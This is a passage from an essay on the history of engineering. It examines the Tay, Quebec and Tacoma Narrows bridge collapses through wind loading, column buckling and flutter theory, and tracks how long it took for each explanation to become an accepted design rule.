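Peter Lewis and Ken Reynolds think the bridge was badly damaged before the storm. Painters who worked on it in the summer of 1879 told the inquiry that it swayed whenever a train crossed. One had seen water slop out of a pail and could feel the movement when the train was half a mile off. In October 1878 Henry Noble, a bricklayer whom Bouch had put in charge of inspection, heard ties rattling. He hammered perhaps 150 slips of iron into the loose joints and did not tell Bouch. Lewis and Reynolds suggest that a kink in the track set the piers swaying, which cracked the lugs a little further with each train. This is fatigue, which Lewis also blamed for the Dee collapse. On enlarged photographs of the wreckage they found one broken lug with lines across it like those left by a crack growing in stages, and about six others that had broken on one side only.

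Lewis and Reynolds also doubt that the wind was strong enough. Baker, who gave evidence for Bouch, had looked for damage to nearby walls and signal boxes and concluded that the pressure never passed 15 pounds per square foot, far below the 35 needed to topple a pier. But in Martin and MacLeod's model, the ties break at a pressure well below the one that would topple the pier. Lewis and Reynolds also convert 68 mph to only 14 pounds per square foot, where the common formula gives 23. George Gabriel Stokes, who had studied moving loads after the Dee collapse, warned the inquiry that ordinary pressure readings had to be multiplied by 1.4 to 2 to give the full load on a structure.

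The sway is weak evidence of cracks, because Lewis and Reynolds themselves calculate that loose joints alone would allow about four inches of sway, more than the workmen reported. Martin and MacLeod estimated that trains had put the lugs through about 74,000 load cycles, assuming 40 trains a day and a pier that swings once in five seconds. A modern cast iron of similar strength survives about a million cycles at 47 per cent of its breaking load. They also estimated that gusts had used only 7 per cent of the lugs' life, by adding up the share that each level of stress would use.

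In 2011 Lewis and Colin Gagg replied that modern iron is a poor guide to Victorian iron, and that the safe level in thick castings can be as low as 34 per cent. They also denied that the storm was exceptional. *Fatigue Theory*, another page on Martin's website, revises the estimate of the pier's swing to nearly once a second, which raises the count to 370,000 cycles. The estimated damage from gusts rises to 16 per cent, or to 62 per cent if the safe level is 33 per cent of the breaking load.

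The wind theorists' numbers are therefore not very reliable. Changing one uncertain property of the iron changes the damage from slight to serious. Even the 62 per cent figure assumes that the lugs broke at about 40 tons, midway between their calculated and measured strengths, and weaker lugs would have sustained more damage.

The weather records are better evidence. An observer near Dundee noted the wind twice a day throughout the bridge's life, taking about 1,700 readings. Only one was above force 9 on the Beaufort scale, which runs from 0 for calm to 12 for a hurricane, and he took it at nine o'clock on the night of the disaster. If fatigue had brought the bridge close to failure, the bridge could have fallen on many other nights, under any of thousands of other trains. Fatigue may well have weakened some lugs, but even without fatigue the ties were too weak for that wind.

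Martin and Shiels find that most structural engineers blame the wind, while most materials specialists blame the lugs. Petroski is an exception, an engineer who accepted the fatigue theory.

### Two reports and the 56-pound rule

The court of inquiry had three members: Barlow, Yolland and Henry Rothery, a lawyer who normally dealt with shipwrecks. Barlow had endorsed Airy's figure, and Yolland had given Bouch the advice about short spans. All three found the cross-bracing too weak for the gale, but they could not agree on a single report. Rothery also called the bridge "badly designed, badly constructed, and badly maintained", and mainly blamed Bouch, who died within the year. According to Rothery, the other two thought that assigning blame was outside their task.

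Barlow and Yolland pointed out that neither the Board of Trade nor the profession had any rule about wind, and they asked the Board to make one. Rothery thought engineers should settle it among themselves, much as Brunel had argued after the Dee. The Board sided with the majority and appointed a committee of five, including Barlow, Yolland and Stokes.

In 1881 the committee recommended designing railway bridges for a wind pressure of 56 pounds per square foot, with a safety factor of 4 for the ironwork and 2 against overturning where only weight resists it. It had studied records from Bidston Observatory, near Liverpool, where the highest pressure in a gale was about *V*²/100, where *V* is the average wind speed over an hour. That is twice what the common formula gives, because a gust blows much harder than the hourly average.

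A designer could apply the rule without understanding gusts. For the pier in the example above, he would multiply 56 pounds per square foot by 3,000 square feet and get 75 tons, whereas Bouch's figure of 10 pounds per square foot gives 13 tons. Barlow's replacement bridge opened in 1887 on much wider piers. In January 2002 it survived a storm with a recorded gust of 105 mph, or 55 pounds per square foot by the common formula.

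### Baker's gauges at the Forth

This level of safety required a lot of steel. Baker and John Fowler took over the Forth crossing from Bouch and designed a huge cantilever bridge, the same type as the Quebec Bridge discussed later. Baker calculated that the main lower tubes near the piers would carry a force of 2,282 tons from the bridge's own weight, 1,022 tons from trains and 2,920 tons from a wind pressure of 56 pounds per square foot.

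Baker complained that the committee had made its recommendations without any special experiments, so he ran his own. He and Fowler set up a pressure board of 300 square feet and two small ones of 1½ square feet on Inchgarvie, an island in the middle of the Forth. When the small swivelling board averaged 27 pounds per square foot in westerly winds, the large one averaged about 18. Over two years the large board showed roughly two thirds of the pressure on a small gauge. Baker thought this was because the fastest threads of air strike a large surface one after another, so the peak pressure never acts on all of it at once.

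Baker distrusted the highest readings. In a storm in January 1884, a small gauge registered 65 pounds. He then showed that suddenly applying a pressure of 20 pounds or less could make the same gauge read 65, because the needle's momentum carried it past the true pressure.

He also needed to know how much one girder shelters the one behind it. He hung a bar by a string at its middle, with a model of part of the bridge at one end and a flat plate at the other, and set it swinging. If the plate met less air resistance than the model, it moved ahead, and he adjusted its size until the two kept level. For a model of a large part of the bridge, the resistance was 9 per cent higher than he had assumed in his calculations. He concluded that 56 pounds over the entire bridge was "considerably in excess of anything likely to be realised".

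Baker's result may also help explain why the Tay bridge survived earlier gales. *Fatigue Theory* argues that gusts in a force 10 wind would have reached 104 mph at the height of the high girders and pressed on the bridge with 65 pounds per square foot. By the same ratio, gusts in a force 9 wind would reach about 88 mph, well above every estimate of the wind speed at which the ties would fail. Yet the bridge had stood through dozens of readings of force 8 or 9. There may have been no train on it at the worst moments, but the strongest gusts were probably too small or too brief to load a whole span.

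### Davenport's statistics of gusts

For decades after Baker, engineers still modelled gusty wind as steady. This gave them a pressure to design for, but they could not calculate how much a flexible structure would sway or how often to expect a given load.

In 1961 the Canadian engineer Alan Davenport, in *The Application of Statistical Concepts to the Wind Loading of Structures*, treated the wind as a random process. He started with the strongest hourly average that a place should expect. For long periods his formula is

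*V* = *U* + *b* ln *r*

where *r* is the return period, the average number of years between winds of at least speed *V*, and *U* and *b* come from local weather records. With *U* at 80 mph and *b* at 9, which are within the range on his map of Britain, the 50-year wind is about 115 mph and the 100-year wind about 121. These speeds apply high up, clear of the ground's friction, and a second formula reduces them for height and for the roughness of the land.

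Davenport then added the gusts. Their speeds scatter around the average in a bell curve, and a graph called a spectrum shows how much of the variation comes from slow gusts and how much from quick ones. A structure responds most to gusts that arrive near its natural rate of swaying, so he multiplied the spectrum by the structure's response at each rate. This gives the typical size of the sway, and the largest sway in an hour is usually three or four times that. He called the ratio of the peak to the average the gust factor, and calculated it for a floodlight mast that sways once in two seconds and a water tower that sways five times a second, because the same wind affects them very differently.

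His figures agree fairly well with the Bidston records. The typical variation in wind speed 33 feet above open country is about 17 per cent of the average. A gust that exceeds the average by three times that variation is about 50 per cent faster than the average wind, so its pressure is a little more than double.

### The four dates

The rule came two years after the collapse and the theory 82 years after. Engineers did not have to wait for the theory because they could overestimate the load and pay for extra metal. But the 56-pound rule treated wind as a steady push, so it did not protect against the growing oscillation that destroyed the Tacoma Narrows Bridge.

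For steady pressure the explanation lag is zero, since a designer in the 1870s who put Rankine's 55 pounds into ordinary statics would have found the piers too weak. The adoption lag is 122 years counting from 1759, when John Smeaton published a table of wind speeds and pressures, or 15 years counting from Rankine's handbook. For gusts, Airy guessed in 1873 that the average pressure is lower on a long span, and Baker later published measurements. By 1972 the British code for buildings used gust speeds with a 50-year return period.

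| | Steady wind pressure | Gusts on a large structure |
|---|---|---|
| First published knowledge | 1759 (Smeaton) or 1866 (Rankine) | 1884 (Baker) |
| Collapse | 1879 | 1879 |
| Accepted predictive explanation | Before the collapse | 1961 (Davenport) |
| Routine design rule | 1881 | By 1972 |
| Explanation lag | 0 years | 82 years |
| Adoption lag | 122 or 15 years | About 88 years |

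## The Quebec Bridge, 1907: compression members that buckled

On the afternoon of 29 August 1907, the southern half of the unfinished Quebec Bridge fell into the St Lawrence River in about fifteen seconds. Seventy-five of the 86 men working on it died. The bridge fell under its own weight and that of the builders' equipment, with no train on it and hardly any wind. Its main members were carrying about three quarters of the load they were designed to bear.

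The Quebec Bridge was a cantilever, like the Forth Bridge. On each side of the channel, a steel frame stands on a pier, with one arm reaching over the water and another reaching back to an anchorage on shore. A lighter span hangs between the two river arms. The arms tend to droop, which stretches their top members and compresses their bottom ones, and the compression is greatest near the pier. Two of these bottom members, called the lower chords, gave way.

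### Euler's formula, and where it stops working

Suppose a force *P* compresses a straight column of length *L*, and something nudges the column so that it bows sideways by a distance *y*. The force now acts off-centre, so it bends the column further with a moment *Py*. The column resists with a moment equal to its curvature times *EI*, where *E* is the stiffness of the material and *I* depends on how far the metal lies from the axis of bending. The two moments balance if

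*EI* d²*y*/d*x*² = −*Py*

If the ends are free to turn, the column bows in half a sine wave, and it can hold that shape only when

*P* = π²*EI*/*L*²

This is Euler's formula. Below this force, the column springs back when the nudge stops. Once the force reaches it, the column stays bent, and any more force makes it collapse. Dividing by the cross-sectional area *A* gives the stress at which it buckles:

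*σ* = π²*E*/(*L*/*r*)²

Here *r* is √(*I*/*A*), roughly the distance of the metal from the axis, and *L*/*r* is the slenderness ratio. The strength of the steel does not appear in the formula.

A round steel rod one inch thick and 50 inches long has a slenderness ratio of 200. *E* for steel is about 30 million pounds per square inch, so the rod should buckle at 7,400 pounds per square inch. That is about a quarter of the elastic limit of bridge steel at the time, the stress beyond which it no longer springs back, which was about 30,000 pounds per square inch. Real rods do behave this way.

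The Quebec chord that failed was 57 feet long with a slenderness ratio of only 35. Euler's formula gives it a buckling stress of 246,000 pounds per square inch, about four times the stress that would tear the steel apart. The formula is wrong here because it treats the steel as elastic at any stress. For this steel it is useful only above a slenderness ratio of about 100, and the main compression members of large bridges have much lower ratios.

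Designers therefore relied on formulas fitted to tests. After the collapse, a Royal Commission of three engineers investigated for the Canadian government. The *Quebec Bridge Inquiry Report* (1908) includes a survey of 176 usable American column tests. Most were on wrought iron, which bridge builders had since given up for steel. The largest column tested had a cross-section of less than 33 square inches, while the Quebec chord had one of 781.

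### Four ribs and a lattice

The chord was a built-up column made of four ribs standing side by side with gaps between them. Each rib was 54 inches deep and a few inches thick, and was made of plates riveted together. Light steel bars, called latticing, ran diagonally across the top and bottom and held the ribs together.

The ribs carry the load, and in a perfectly straight column the lattice bars carry almost none of it. But without the bars, the ribs buckle easily. With the stiffness figures that the Royal Commission used, Euler's formula gives a total buckling load of about 770,000 pounds for the four ribs standing separately, and the chord was carrying 14 million pounds when it failed. Ribs tied together so firmly that they bend as one piece are 250 times as stiff as the same ribs standing separately.

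The force on the latticing depends on how straight the column is. If the load runs at a small angle *θ* to the column's axis, it has a sideways part

*S* = *Pθ*

which the lattice bars have to pass from rib to rib. If the bars stretch or their rivets slip, the ribs bow further. This increases the angle, which increases the sideways force again.

For the Quebec chord, an angle of 0.0066, or 4½ inches in 57 feet, would have put about 50,000 pounds on the most heavily loaded bars. In the commissioners' tests, bars of this design were slowly giving way at that load and broke at about 60,000 pounds. Each bar had only 1.15 square inches of steel at its weakest point. Each outer rib should have been less slender between its fastenings than the chord as a whole, but it was more slender.

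The Royal Commission's *A Comparison of the Design for Certain Chords of the Quebec Bridge* (1908) shows that the designers used the same latticing on this chord as on one of 301 square inches. This chord had less lattice and fewer rivets for its size than the chords of earlier large cantilever bridges.

### A longer span and a heavier bridge

In 1900 Theodore Cooper, an eminent New York engineer and the bridge company's consultant, recommended lengthening the main span from 1,600 to 1,800 feet. The piers would then stand in shallower water, clear of the worst ice, and take a year less to build. The change also made the span the longest in the world.

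A designer has to estimate a bridge's weight before calculating the forces in it, then size the members, add up their weight and correct the estimate. Peter Szlapka, chief designer at the contractor, the Phoenix Bridge Company of Pennsylvania, put off the correction until at least eighteen months after the company had started making the steel. UNC Charlotte's *Bridge Failure Cases* reports that the real weight exceeded the estimate by 18 per cent in the hanging span, 20 per cent in the river arm and 30 per cent in the shore arm. It attributes the errors to figures left over from the 1,600-foot design, though the commissioners found no satisfactory explanation. The extra weight raised the stress in the main chords by about 10 per cent. Cooper accepted this because the alternatives were to strengthen a half-built bridge or start again.

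Cooper had already set the permitted stresses very high, at about 21,000 pounds per square inch in ordinary use and 24,000 in extreme conditions. The engineers of the Forth Bridge had allowed only 17,000 in compression, with stronger steel. The Royal Commission thought 24,000 could be safe if the designers had the loads right, made the details strong enough and used steel with an elastic limit of 32,000, as Cooper seems to have assumed. But it estimated the elastic limit of the riveted plates at perhaps 27,000. A stress 10 per cent above 24,000 would be 26,400, so the finished bridge might have had almost no margin.

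These two mistakes would have condemned the bridge sooner or later, but they do not explain why it fell when it did. On 29 August the stress in the chord was about 18,000 pounds per square inch, well below Cooper's limit. The latticing was too weak even for the ordinary loads of construction, and the extra weight only made the collapse happen sooner.

### Three weeks of bending

The builders left the joints between chords slightly open, expecting them to close as the weight of the growing bridge brought the chords into line. Until then, the ends touched only along one edge and some bolts were loose, so the load on the chords was off-center.

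In early August 1907, Norman McLure, Cooper's inspector at the site, reported that the ribs at one joint were out of line. John Deans, the contractor's chief engineer, thought the ribs had been bent in the workshop. Cooper suggested that a swinging beam had hit the steel. McLure, who had inspected these members before they went up, was fairly sure that they had bent under load.

On 27 August he found that a chord in the shore arm was 2¼ inches out of line, up from ¾ inch a week or so earlier. Arthur Birks, the contractor's engineer on site, argued that the bend must be old, because the stresses were still far below the designed maximum. According to the Royal Commission, he realised that if the bend was new, the bridge was doomed.

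The foreman said he would stop work, then changed his mind overnight and moved a crane forward. Edward Hoare, the bridge company's chief engineer, let him continue. Hoare wrote to Cooper that "the moral effect of holding up the work would be very bad", and that the men might leave for the season.

McLure went to New York and met Cooper late in the morning of 29 August. At 12:16 Cooper telegraphed the contractor's office in Pennsylvania: "Add no more load to bridge till after due consideration of facts." He believed work had already stopped and thought the office would act faster than the site. McLure had promised to telegraph the site himself but did not. Deans read the message at about three o'clock and waited for McLure, who arrived at about five. The bridge fell at almost the minute they decided to leave the matter until morning.

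Szlapka had worked out the forces in the bent chord that same day. He calculated that each lattice bar carried 21,600 pounds, which stressed its rivets to 18,000 pounds per square inch, the most the specification allowed even in extreme conditions. The office still told the site it was safe to carry on.

The commissioners concluded that nobody could have saved the bridge after 27 August, but that better judgement might have prevented the deaths. Birks and the foreman were among the dead. According to UNC Charlotte, 38 Mohawk ironworkers from the village of Caughnawaga had gone to work on the bridge, and 33 of them died.

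### The model chords

In November 1907 the Phoenix Bridge Company built a one-third scale model of the failed chord and crushed it in its own testing machine. At a nominal stress of 26,850 pounds per square inch, the lattice rivets sheared and the model collapsed. The engineers watching saw no sign of failure beforehand and could not tell which part failed first. William Burr, the professor who ran the test, corrected for friction in the machine and for the model's rivets being relatively stronger than the full-size ones. His corrected figure was about 19,000, close to the stress in the real chord when it failed.

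In January the Royal Commission tested a second model with two ribs instead of four, twice as many rivets in each lattice connection, and lattice bars that were 50% heavier. It reached a nominal 37,000, and this time the ribs buckled while the latticing was under little strain. The stronger latticing had raised the column's strength by more than a third.

These tests are strong evidence for the commissioners' explanation, and the designers could have run them before building anything. The Phoenix machine was the most powerful of its kind, and its owners had told the designers to run any special tests they needed. The designers used it for dozens of tests on eyebars, the bridge's main tension members, but never tested a compression member. Cooper later said that no machine could have tested the chords. That was true at full size, but a third-scale model would have been enough.

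### The theory of stocky columns, and the theory the designers needed

In 1889 Friedrich Engesser, a German engineer, proposed a way to extend Euler's formula to stocky columns. Beyond the elastic limit, steel shortens more for each added unit of stress, so its stiffness falls. Engesser replaced *E* with this lower stiffness, the tangent modulus *E*ₜ. For a column as stocky as the Quebec chord, the formula then gives 30,000 pounds per square inch if *E*ₜ has dropped to 3.7 million, an eighth of the original value. Steel loses stiffness that quickly near its elastic limit, so a column this stocky fails near 30,000, far below the 246,000 that the formula gives with the original *E*.

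Armand Considère, a French engineer, pointed out in the same year that a bending column is not equally soft on both sides. The inside of the curve takes more compression, but the outside loses some, and steel that is unloading recovers its full stiffness *E*. The effective stiffness should therefore lie somewhere between *E*ₜ and *E*. Engesser came to accept this, and in 1910 Theodore von Kármán worked out the combined value for particular cross-sections and supported it with careful tests. For a rectangular column it is

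*E*ᵣ = 4*EE*ₜ/(√*E* + √*E*ₜ)²

This gives a higher buckling load than Engesser's first theory, but many columns in later tests failed close to the lower load. F. R. Shanley, an American aircraft engineer, explained why in 1947. Von Kármán had assumed that a column stays straight until it buckles under a constant load. A real column can start to bend while its load is still rising, so the outside of the curve need not unload. Bending starts at Engesser's original load, and the column can carry only a little more after that.

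These theories would not have saved the Quebec Bridge, because they treat a column as a single piece, and the Quebec chord came apart at a stress well below the elastic limit. Its designers needed a theory of latticing, which was much harder to find. Engesser had published one in 1891, but in German. Szlapka told the inquiry that after a careful search he had found only one rule, in an American textbook called *Modern Framed Structures*, and the commissioners found little more.

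They also applied the available formulas to the failed chord and got very different answers. Engesser's method required 7.04 square inches of steel in each lattice bar. The textbook rule gave anything from 0.75 to 3.36, depending on the column formula used. Szlapka's own version, calculated correctly, would have given 0.37, so his bars of 1.15 had about three times the area his rule required. Engineers in 1904 had nothing to show them that Engesser's formula was the right one.

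C. C. Schneider, whom the government hired after the collapse to review the design, was less forgiving. He insisted that engineers could calculate the forces in lattice bars accurately enough to make them safe. The commissioners' method supports him up to a point, since *S* = *Pθ* is simple statics, but *θ* is hard to choose because it depends on how crooked the finished column will be.

### Would an independent check have saved it?

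Cooper was in poor health and never visited the site after the steelwork began. Hoare, the most senior engineer on site, had never worked on a bridge longer than about 300 feet. Szlapka did visit, but Petroski notes in American Scientist that he had no field experience and could not interpret the warning signs. Nobody at Quebec had both the knowledge to recognise the danger and the confidence to stop work.

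Collingwood Schreiber, the government's chief railway engineer, proposed hiring an independent consultant with authority to review Cooper's decisions. According to UNC Charlotte, Cooper objected, "This puts me in the position of a subordinate, which I cannot accept." Schreiber gave way, and government approval became a formality. The bridge engineer in Schreiber's department questioned the high stresses, but the department accepted them because of Cooper's reputation.

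A second engineer would very probably have caught the error in the weight, because finding it took only arithmetic. He might well have objected to the stresses too. He would have been less likely to catch the flaw in the latticing, since he would have had the same textbooks. Of the six great cantilevers that the Royal Commission compared, only the Quebec Bridge was designed by the contractor's staff rather than by independent engineers. But the independent engineers who were designing New York's Blackwell's Island Bridge at the same time allowed similarly extreme stresses and gave many of its details similar proportions.

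The problem also went unnoticed because builders had sized latticing by practical rules for 25 years without a comparable failure. The commissioners thought this was because builders rarely loaded the steel much above half its elastic limit. According to the forensic engineer Sean Brady, a 1977 study by Sibly and Walker found the same pattern in several collapses, in which a factor that hardly matters in small structures becomes decisive in large ones.

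The gap in theory explains why a competent designer could make the latticing too weak, but nobody discovered the weakness in time because of how the project was organised. The organisation seems more to blame. The commissioners wrote that engineers knew too little to design such a bridge economically, but enough to build a safe one with more metal. An engineer who knows that his theory is poor can test a model or add steel. Cooper and Szlapka did neither, and Cooper had made sure that nobody could overrule them.

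The government took over the project and appointed a board of engineers. The permitted stress in compression fell to 14,000 pounds per square inch, and the builders closed and riveted each compression joint before adding more weight. The new arms stood, but on 11 September 1916, as the builders were hoisting the 5,000-ton middle span from the river, a steel casting in the lifting gear broke. The engineers' additional checks had fixed the chords but missed the weak casting. The span slid into the water and 13 men died. The builders raised a replacement the following year, and the bridge is still in use.

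### The four dates

| | Latticing too weak | Stocky column stressed beyond its elastic limit |
|---|---|---|
| First published knowledge | 1891 (Engesser) | 1889 (Engesser, Considère) |
| Collapse | 1907 | 1907 |
| Accepted predictive explanation | 1908 (Royal Commission, Schneider) | 1947 (Shanley) |
| Routine design rule | By the 1920s | 1961 |
| Explanation lag | 1 year | 40 years |
| Adoption lag | About 30 years | 72 years |

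The table's first column describes what happened at Quebec. Its date of 1908 is a little early, because engineers went on arguing about how much sideways force to allow for. By the 1920s American specifications included a rule for setting it. In the table's second column, counting from von Kármán's work instead of Shanley's would cut the explanation lag to 3 years. The American code for steel buildings based its rule for steel columns on the tangent modulus in 1961. Before that, designers used formulas fitted to tests, which were safe enough as long as their columns resembled the ones tested.

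## The Tacoma Narrows Bridge, 1940: oscillation driven by the wind

After the Quebec Bridge fell, engineers preferred suspension bridges for their longest spans. The one across the Tacoma Narrows, a windy strait in Washington State, opened in July 1940. Its main span of 2,800 feet was the world's third longest suspension span. It fell on 7 November in a wind of 42 mph, although *Revisiting the Galloping Gertie* (Cheruku, 2018) notes that the design allowed for 120 mph. That allowance was for the steady push of the wind, which had been the danger at the Tay Bridge. At Tacoma the deck twisted back and forth, and this motion drew more and more energy from the wind. Engineers call this flutter. Light suspension bridges had moved in similar ways a century earlier, and engineers had learned then how to stop the motion.

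### What nineteenth-century engineers knew

Thomas Telford's bridge over the Menai Strait in Wales, with a span of 580 feet, was the first great modern suspension bridge. Billington and Deodatis, in *Performance of the Menai Straits Bridge Before and After Reconstruction*, write that Telford suspected the deck would need stiffening trusses but left them out to save money and waited to see what happened. A storm in February 1826, a week after the opening, broke 48 of the suspenders that held up the deck. William Provis, one of Telford's engineers, blamed the chains and braced them together.

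This seemed to work until January 1836, when a gale sent waves along the deck that measured 16 feet from crest to trough. The deck moved far more than the chains, so Provis concluded that the deck itself needed stiffening. He could not get approval until another storm tore part of the roadway loose in 1839. He then made the deck heavier and much stiffer, and it lasted 53 years.

Other suspension bridges fared worse. In its history of the Tacoma bridge, the state transport department (WSDOT) counts ten that wind destroyed or badly damaged between 1818 and 1889 (*1940 Narrows Bridge*). One was at Wheeling, West Virginia, in 1854. An account quoted in *Structural instability of nonlinear plates modelling suspension bridges* (2015) describes its deck twisting and writhing until it was almost upside down.

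John Roebling, who later designed the Brooklyn Bridge, studied these failures before building his own bridges. *Success & Failure* (The Bent of Tau Beta Pi, 2007) describes him as treating them as lessons rather than reasons to give up on suspension bridges. He used deep trusses to stiffen the deck and diagonal stays to check any movement before it could grow. According to Drew's *Modern suspension bridges*, Roebling was also the first to realise how much a bridge's own weight stiffens it, while building his bridge at Niagara Falls.

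His methods worked so well that engineers stopped thinking about the problem. *Theory and History of Suspension Bridge Design from 1823 to 1940* (Buonopane and Billington, 1993) finds that movement in the wind was a main reason engineers adopted the stiffening truss. But the theories they then used to size the truss treated it much like an ordinary beam under traffic. A designer who knew the truss only from these calculations would see no harm in making it shallower, as long as it could still carry the traffic.

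### Deflection theory and the case for lighter decks

A heavy vehicle on a suspension bridge pulls the cable out of shape, and the truss limits this by spreading the load. The older "elastic" theory assumed that the cable keeps its shape, which gives a bending moment in the truss of

*M* = *M*₀ − *hy*

Here *M*₀ is the moment that the traffic would cause in a simple beam, *h* is the extra horizontal pull it puts in the cable, and *y* is the cable's depth below its ends. In 1888 the Austrian engineer Josef Melan took account of the fact that the cable sinks with the deck. If both sink by *v*, the moment becomes

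*M* = *M*₀ − *hy* − (*H* + *h*)*v*

where *H* is the pull that the dead load already puts in the cable. The new term makes the moment smaller, so the truss needs less steel. This is deflection theory.

*H* is *wL*²/8*f* for a bridge with weight *w* per foot, span *L* and cable sag *f*. The Tacoma bridge weighed 5,700 pounds per foot and its cables sagged 232 feet, so *H* was about 24 million pounds. Each foot that the deck sank therefore reduced the moment in the girders by at least 24 million foot-pounds. With a deeper sag of 280 feet, *H* would have been only 20 million pounds. A designer can stiffen a bridge against traffic by making it heavier or its cables flatter, without deepening the truss.

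Leon Moisseiff, an engineer working for New York City, translated Melan's work and applied it to the Manhattan Bridge, which opened in 1909. The George Washington Bridge, also in New York, opened in 1931 with a span of 3,500 feet and no stiffening truss. In 1933 Moisseiff and a colleague, F. Lienhard, extended the method to a steady wind from the side. The theory is sound for loads like these, and engineers still use it. But it leaves out motion, so designers cannot use it to predict whether a small oscillation will die away or grow.

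The George Washington Bridge could do without a truss largely because it weighed 31,000 pounds per foot. With the same ratio of sag to span, its cables would pull nearly seven times as hard as Tacoma's. It was also wide relative to its span, which was 33 times its width. That ratio was 47 for the slender Golden Gate Bridge and 72 for Tacoma. A wider deck resists twisting better because the cables pull on its opposite edges and have more leverage when they are farther apart. Moisseiff's design for Tacoma was both narrow and light, so it had little resistance to twisting.

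### Reviewers who trusted the designer

Clark Eldridge, a state engineer, drew up the first design for the Narrows, a conventional bridge with trusses 25 feet deep, at a cost of $11 million. The federal agency helping to pay thought this was too much. Moisseiff offered to do it for $7 million, and replaced the trusses with solid steel girders only 8 feet deep. Forecasts of light traffic justified only two lanes, so both designs were narrow.

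In August 1938 three engineers acting on behalf of the state reviewed Moisseiff's plans. *Tacoma Narrows Bridge Failure 1940* (Griggs, 2022) quotes their report. They had no time to check the stresses in the cables and trusses, but had "full confidence in Mr. Moisseiff". They admitted that the width was unprecedented but argued that deflection theory had shown it to be harmless, and that the span could safely be even longer. A fourth reviewer, T. L. Condon, said he was not qualified to check the calculations, but the narrowness bothered him and he recommended a wider deck. The state built the bridge without widening the deck. When it was finished, the federal agency's field engineer refused to accept it because of what he called faults in the design, but his superiors overruled him.

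Tacoma had four independent reviewers, which Theodore Cooper had not allowed at Quebec, but they did not prevent the collapse. A thorough check of the stresses probably would not have prevented it either, because the bridge met every requirement of the accepted theory. Condon came closest to identifying the real danger because he compared the bridge with earlier ones, a method that deflection theory had seemed to make unnecessary.

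### Warnings from other bridges

Several new suspension bridges were already moving in the wind. Brady cites Sibly and Walker's examples, from small undulations in the Golden Gate Bridge to potentially destructive oscillations in the Thousand Islands Bridge, between New York State and Canada. Moisseiff had seen movement in two bridges he had worked on, Deer Isle in Maine and the Bronx-Whitestone in New York. Engineers were adding cables to such bridges, but Petroski reports in American Scientist that they could not agree on where the cables should run.

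Some of these warnings came too late to affect the design, because the Bronx-Whitestone Bridge opened in 1939, when the Tacoma bridge was already under construction. But the century-old warnings from Menai and Wheeling were in print. In 1894, the US Army's chief engineer had also told a Board of Officers of the Engineer Corps to include wind pressure and oscillation in its study of how long a suspension bridge could be. WSDOT's *Lessons from the failure of a great machine* explains that designers in the 1930s blamed the old collapses on heavy traffic and poor workmanship.

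Warning signs appeared at Tacoma while the builders were still laying the deck, which rose and fell in the wind. Moisseiff assured them that this was not a problem. After the opening, drivers nicknamed the bridge Galloping Gertie and watched cars ahead of them disappear behind waves in the road. Stronger wind did not always cause larger motion. Observers once recorded 48-inch waves in a breeze of 3 or 4 mph, while on other days the deck stayed still in winds of up to 35 mph.

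The state asked Frederick Farquharson, an engineering professor at the University of Washington, to find a way to stop the oscillation. He tested a 54-foot model in a wind tunnel. Meanwhile, engineers fitted the bridge with hydraulic buffers at the towers, which did little, and tied down the side spans with cables, which snapped in the first storm. Farquharson suggested either drilling holes in the solid girders or covering them with rounded shields so that the wind would flow past more smoothly. The state chose the shields and ordered the steel in early November. The shields might not have saved the bridge, since federal investigators later found some evidence that streamlining would have made the deck less stable in twisting.

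Everyone was trying to reduce the bouncing, which they saw as an annoyance. Eldridge told a newspaper that it was not dangerous. By then the bridge had survived four months of it, and the vertical waves had never grown without limit.

### The collapse

On the morning of 7 November, the deck rippled 36 to 38 times a minute in a wind that rose from 38 to 42 mph. Griggs (2022) gives the height of the waves as 3 feet from trough to crest. Farquharson was on the bridge to film and time them.

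A few minutes after ten, the motion suddenly changed, and the deck began to twist about its centre line, with one half of the span tilting left while the other tilted right. The tilt soon reached 45 degrees each way. Leonard Coatsworth, a newspaper reporter, left his car and crawled off the bridge, as did two other people. His daughter's dog was still in the car. Farquharson went out to fetch it, but the dog bit him and refused to leave, and it was the only casualty.

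The deck twisted for about an hour. At 11:02 a 600-foot section fell into the water, and most of the remaining span followed about six minutes later. With the weight of the main span gone, the side spans sagged and pulled the towers 12 feet towards the shore.

Farquharson timed the twisting with a stopwatch at about 12 twists a minute. Olson, Wolf and Hook (2015), in *The Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapse*, found that the video copies of the film most people have seen show the twisting 50 per cent too fast, because technicians mistook silent film shot at 16 frames a second for sound film shot at 24.

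### How a steady wind can make a deck twist

MIT OpenCourseWare's *The Tacoma Narrows Bridge* gives a simple model. Take a slice of the deck far from the towers, and let *θ* be its angle from the horizontal. If something twists the slice and lets go, it rocks back and forth. The wind adds a force *F*, so that

d²*θ*/d*t*² + *b* d*θ*/d*t* + *ω*²*θ* = *F*

The constant *ω* sets how fast the deck rocks. The constant *b* is its damping, which measures how quickly friction in the structure uses up the energy of the motion. The wind's force depends on how the deck is tilted and how fast it is turning, roughly as

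*F* = *a*₀*θ* + *a*₁ d*θ*/d*t*

Moving these terms to the left-hand side gives

d²*θ*/d*t*² + (*b* − *a*₁) d*θ*/d*t* + (*ω*² − *a*₀)*θ* = 0

The *a*₀ term changes the rate of rocking only slightly. The *a*₁ term matters much more because it changes the damping. In a light wind *a*₁ is negative, so the air helps to damp the deck's motion. As the wind gets stronger, *a*₁ becomes positive, and above a critical speed it exceeds *b*, which makes the total damping negative. The size of the swings changes as e^*kt*, where *k* = (*a*₁ − *b*)/2, so above that speed each swing is larger than the last.

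Suppose *b* is 0.012 per second, and *a*₁ is zero at 38 mph and rises by 0.006 for each mph above that. These illustrative values put the critical speed at 40 mph, about where it was at Tacoma. At 38 mph, *k* is −0.006, and a twist halves about every two minutes. At 42 mph, *k* is +0.006, and a twist doubles about every two minutes. Each five-second swing is only 3 per cent larger than the one before, but a twist of one degree would reach 45 degrees in under 11 minutes. A real deck does not follow the equation that far, because other effects slow the growth of very large swings.

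An increase of 4 mph in wind speed is therefore enough to make oscillations that would have died out grow until they destroy the deck. This is why months of harmless bouncing showed so little about the danger. A static calculation also misses the danger, because both of the wind's terms are zero when the deck is level and at rest.

The deck's shape allowed the wind to add energy to the twisting. When the deck tilts, air breaks away from the edge of the solid girder facing the wind and forms a vortex, or swirl, above or below the roadway. The vortex lifts and twists the deck further. As the deck swings back, new vortices form in time with it and push it in the direction it is already moving. Air flows more smoothly past a thin, streamlined deck and passes through an open truss.

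### Why the resonance account fails

Many physics textbooks have used Tacoma as an example of resonance, in which a small push repeated at the right rhythm builds up a large swing. This explanation appeared in the *New York Times* two days after the collapse. In the 1960s, a popular classroom film repeated it in a title card, and the widely used textbooks by David Halliday and Robert Resnick also included it.

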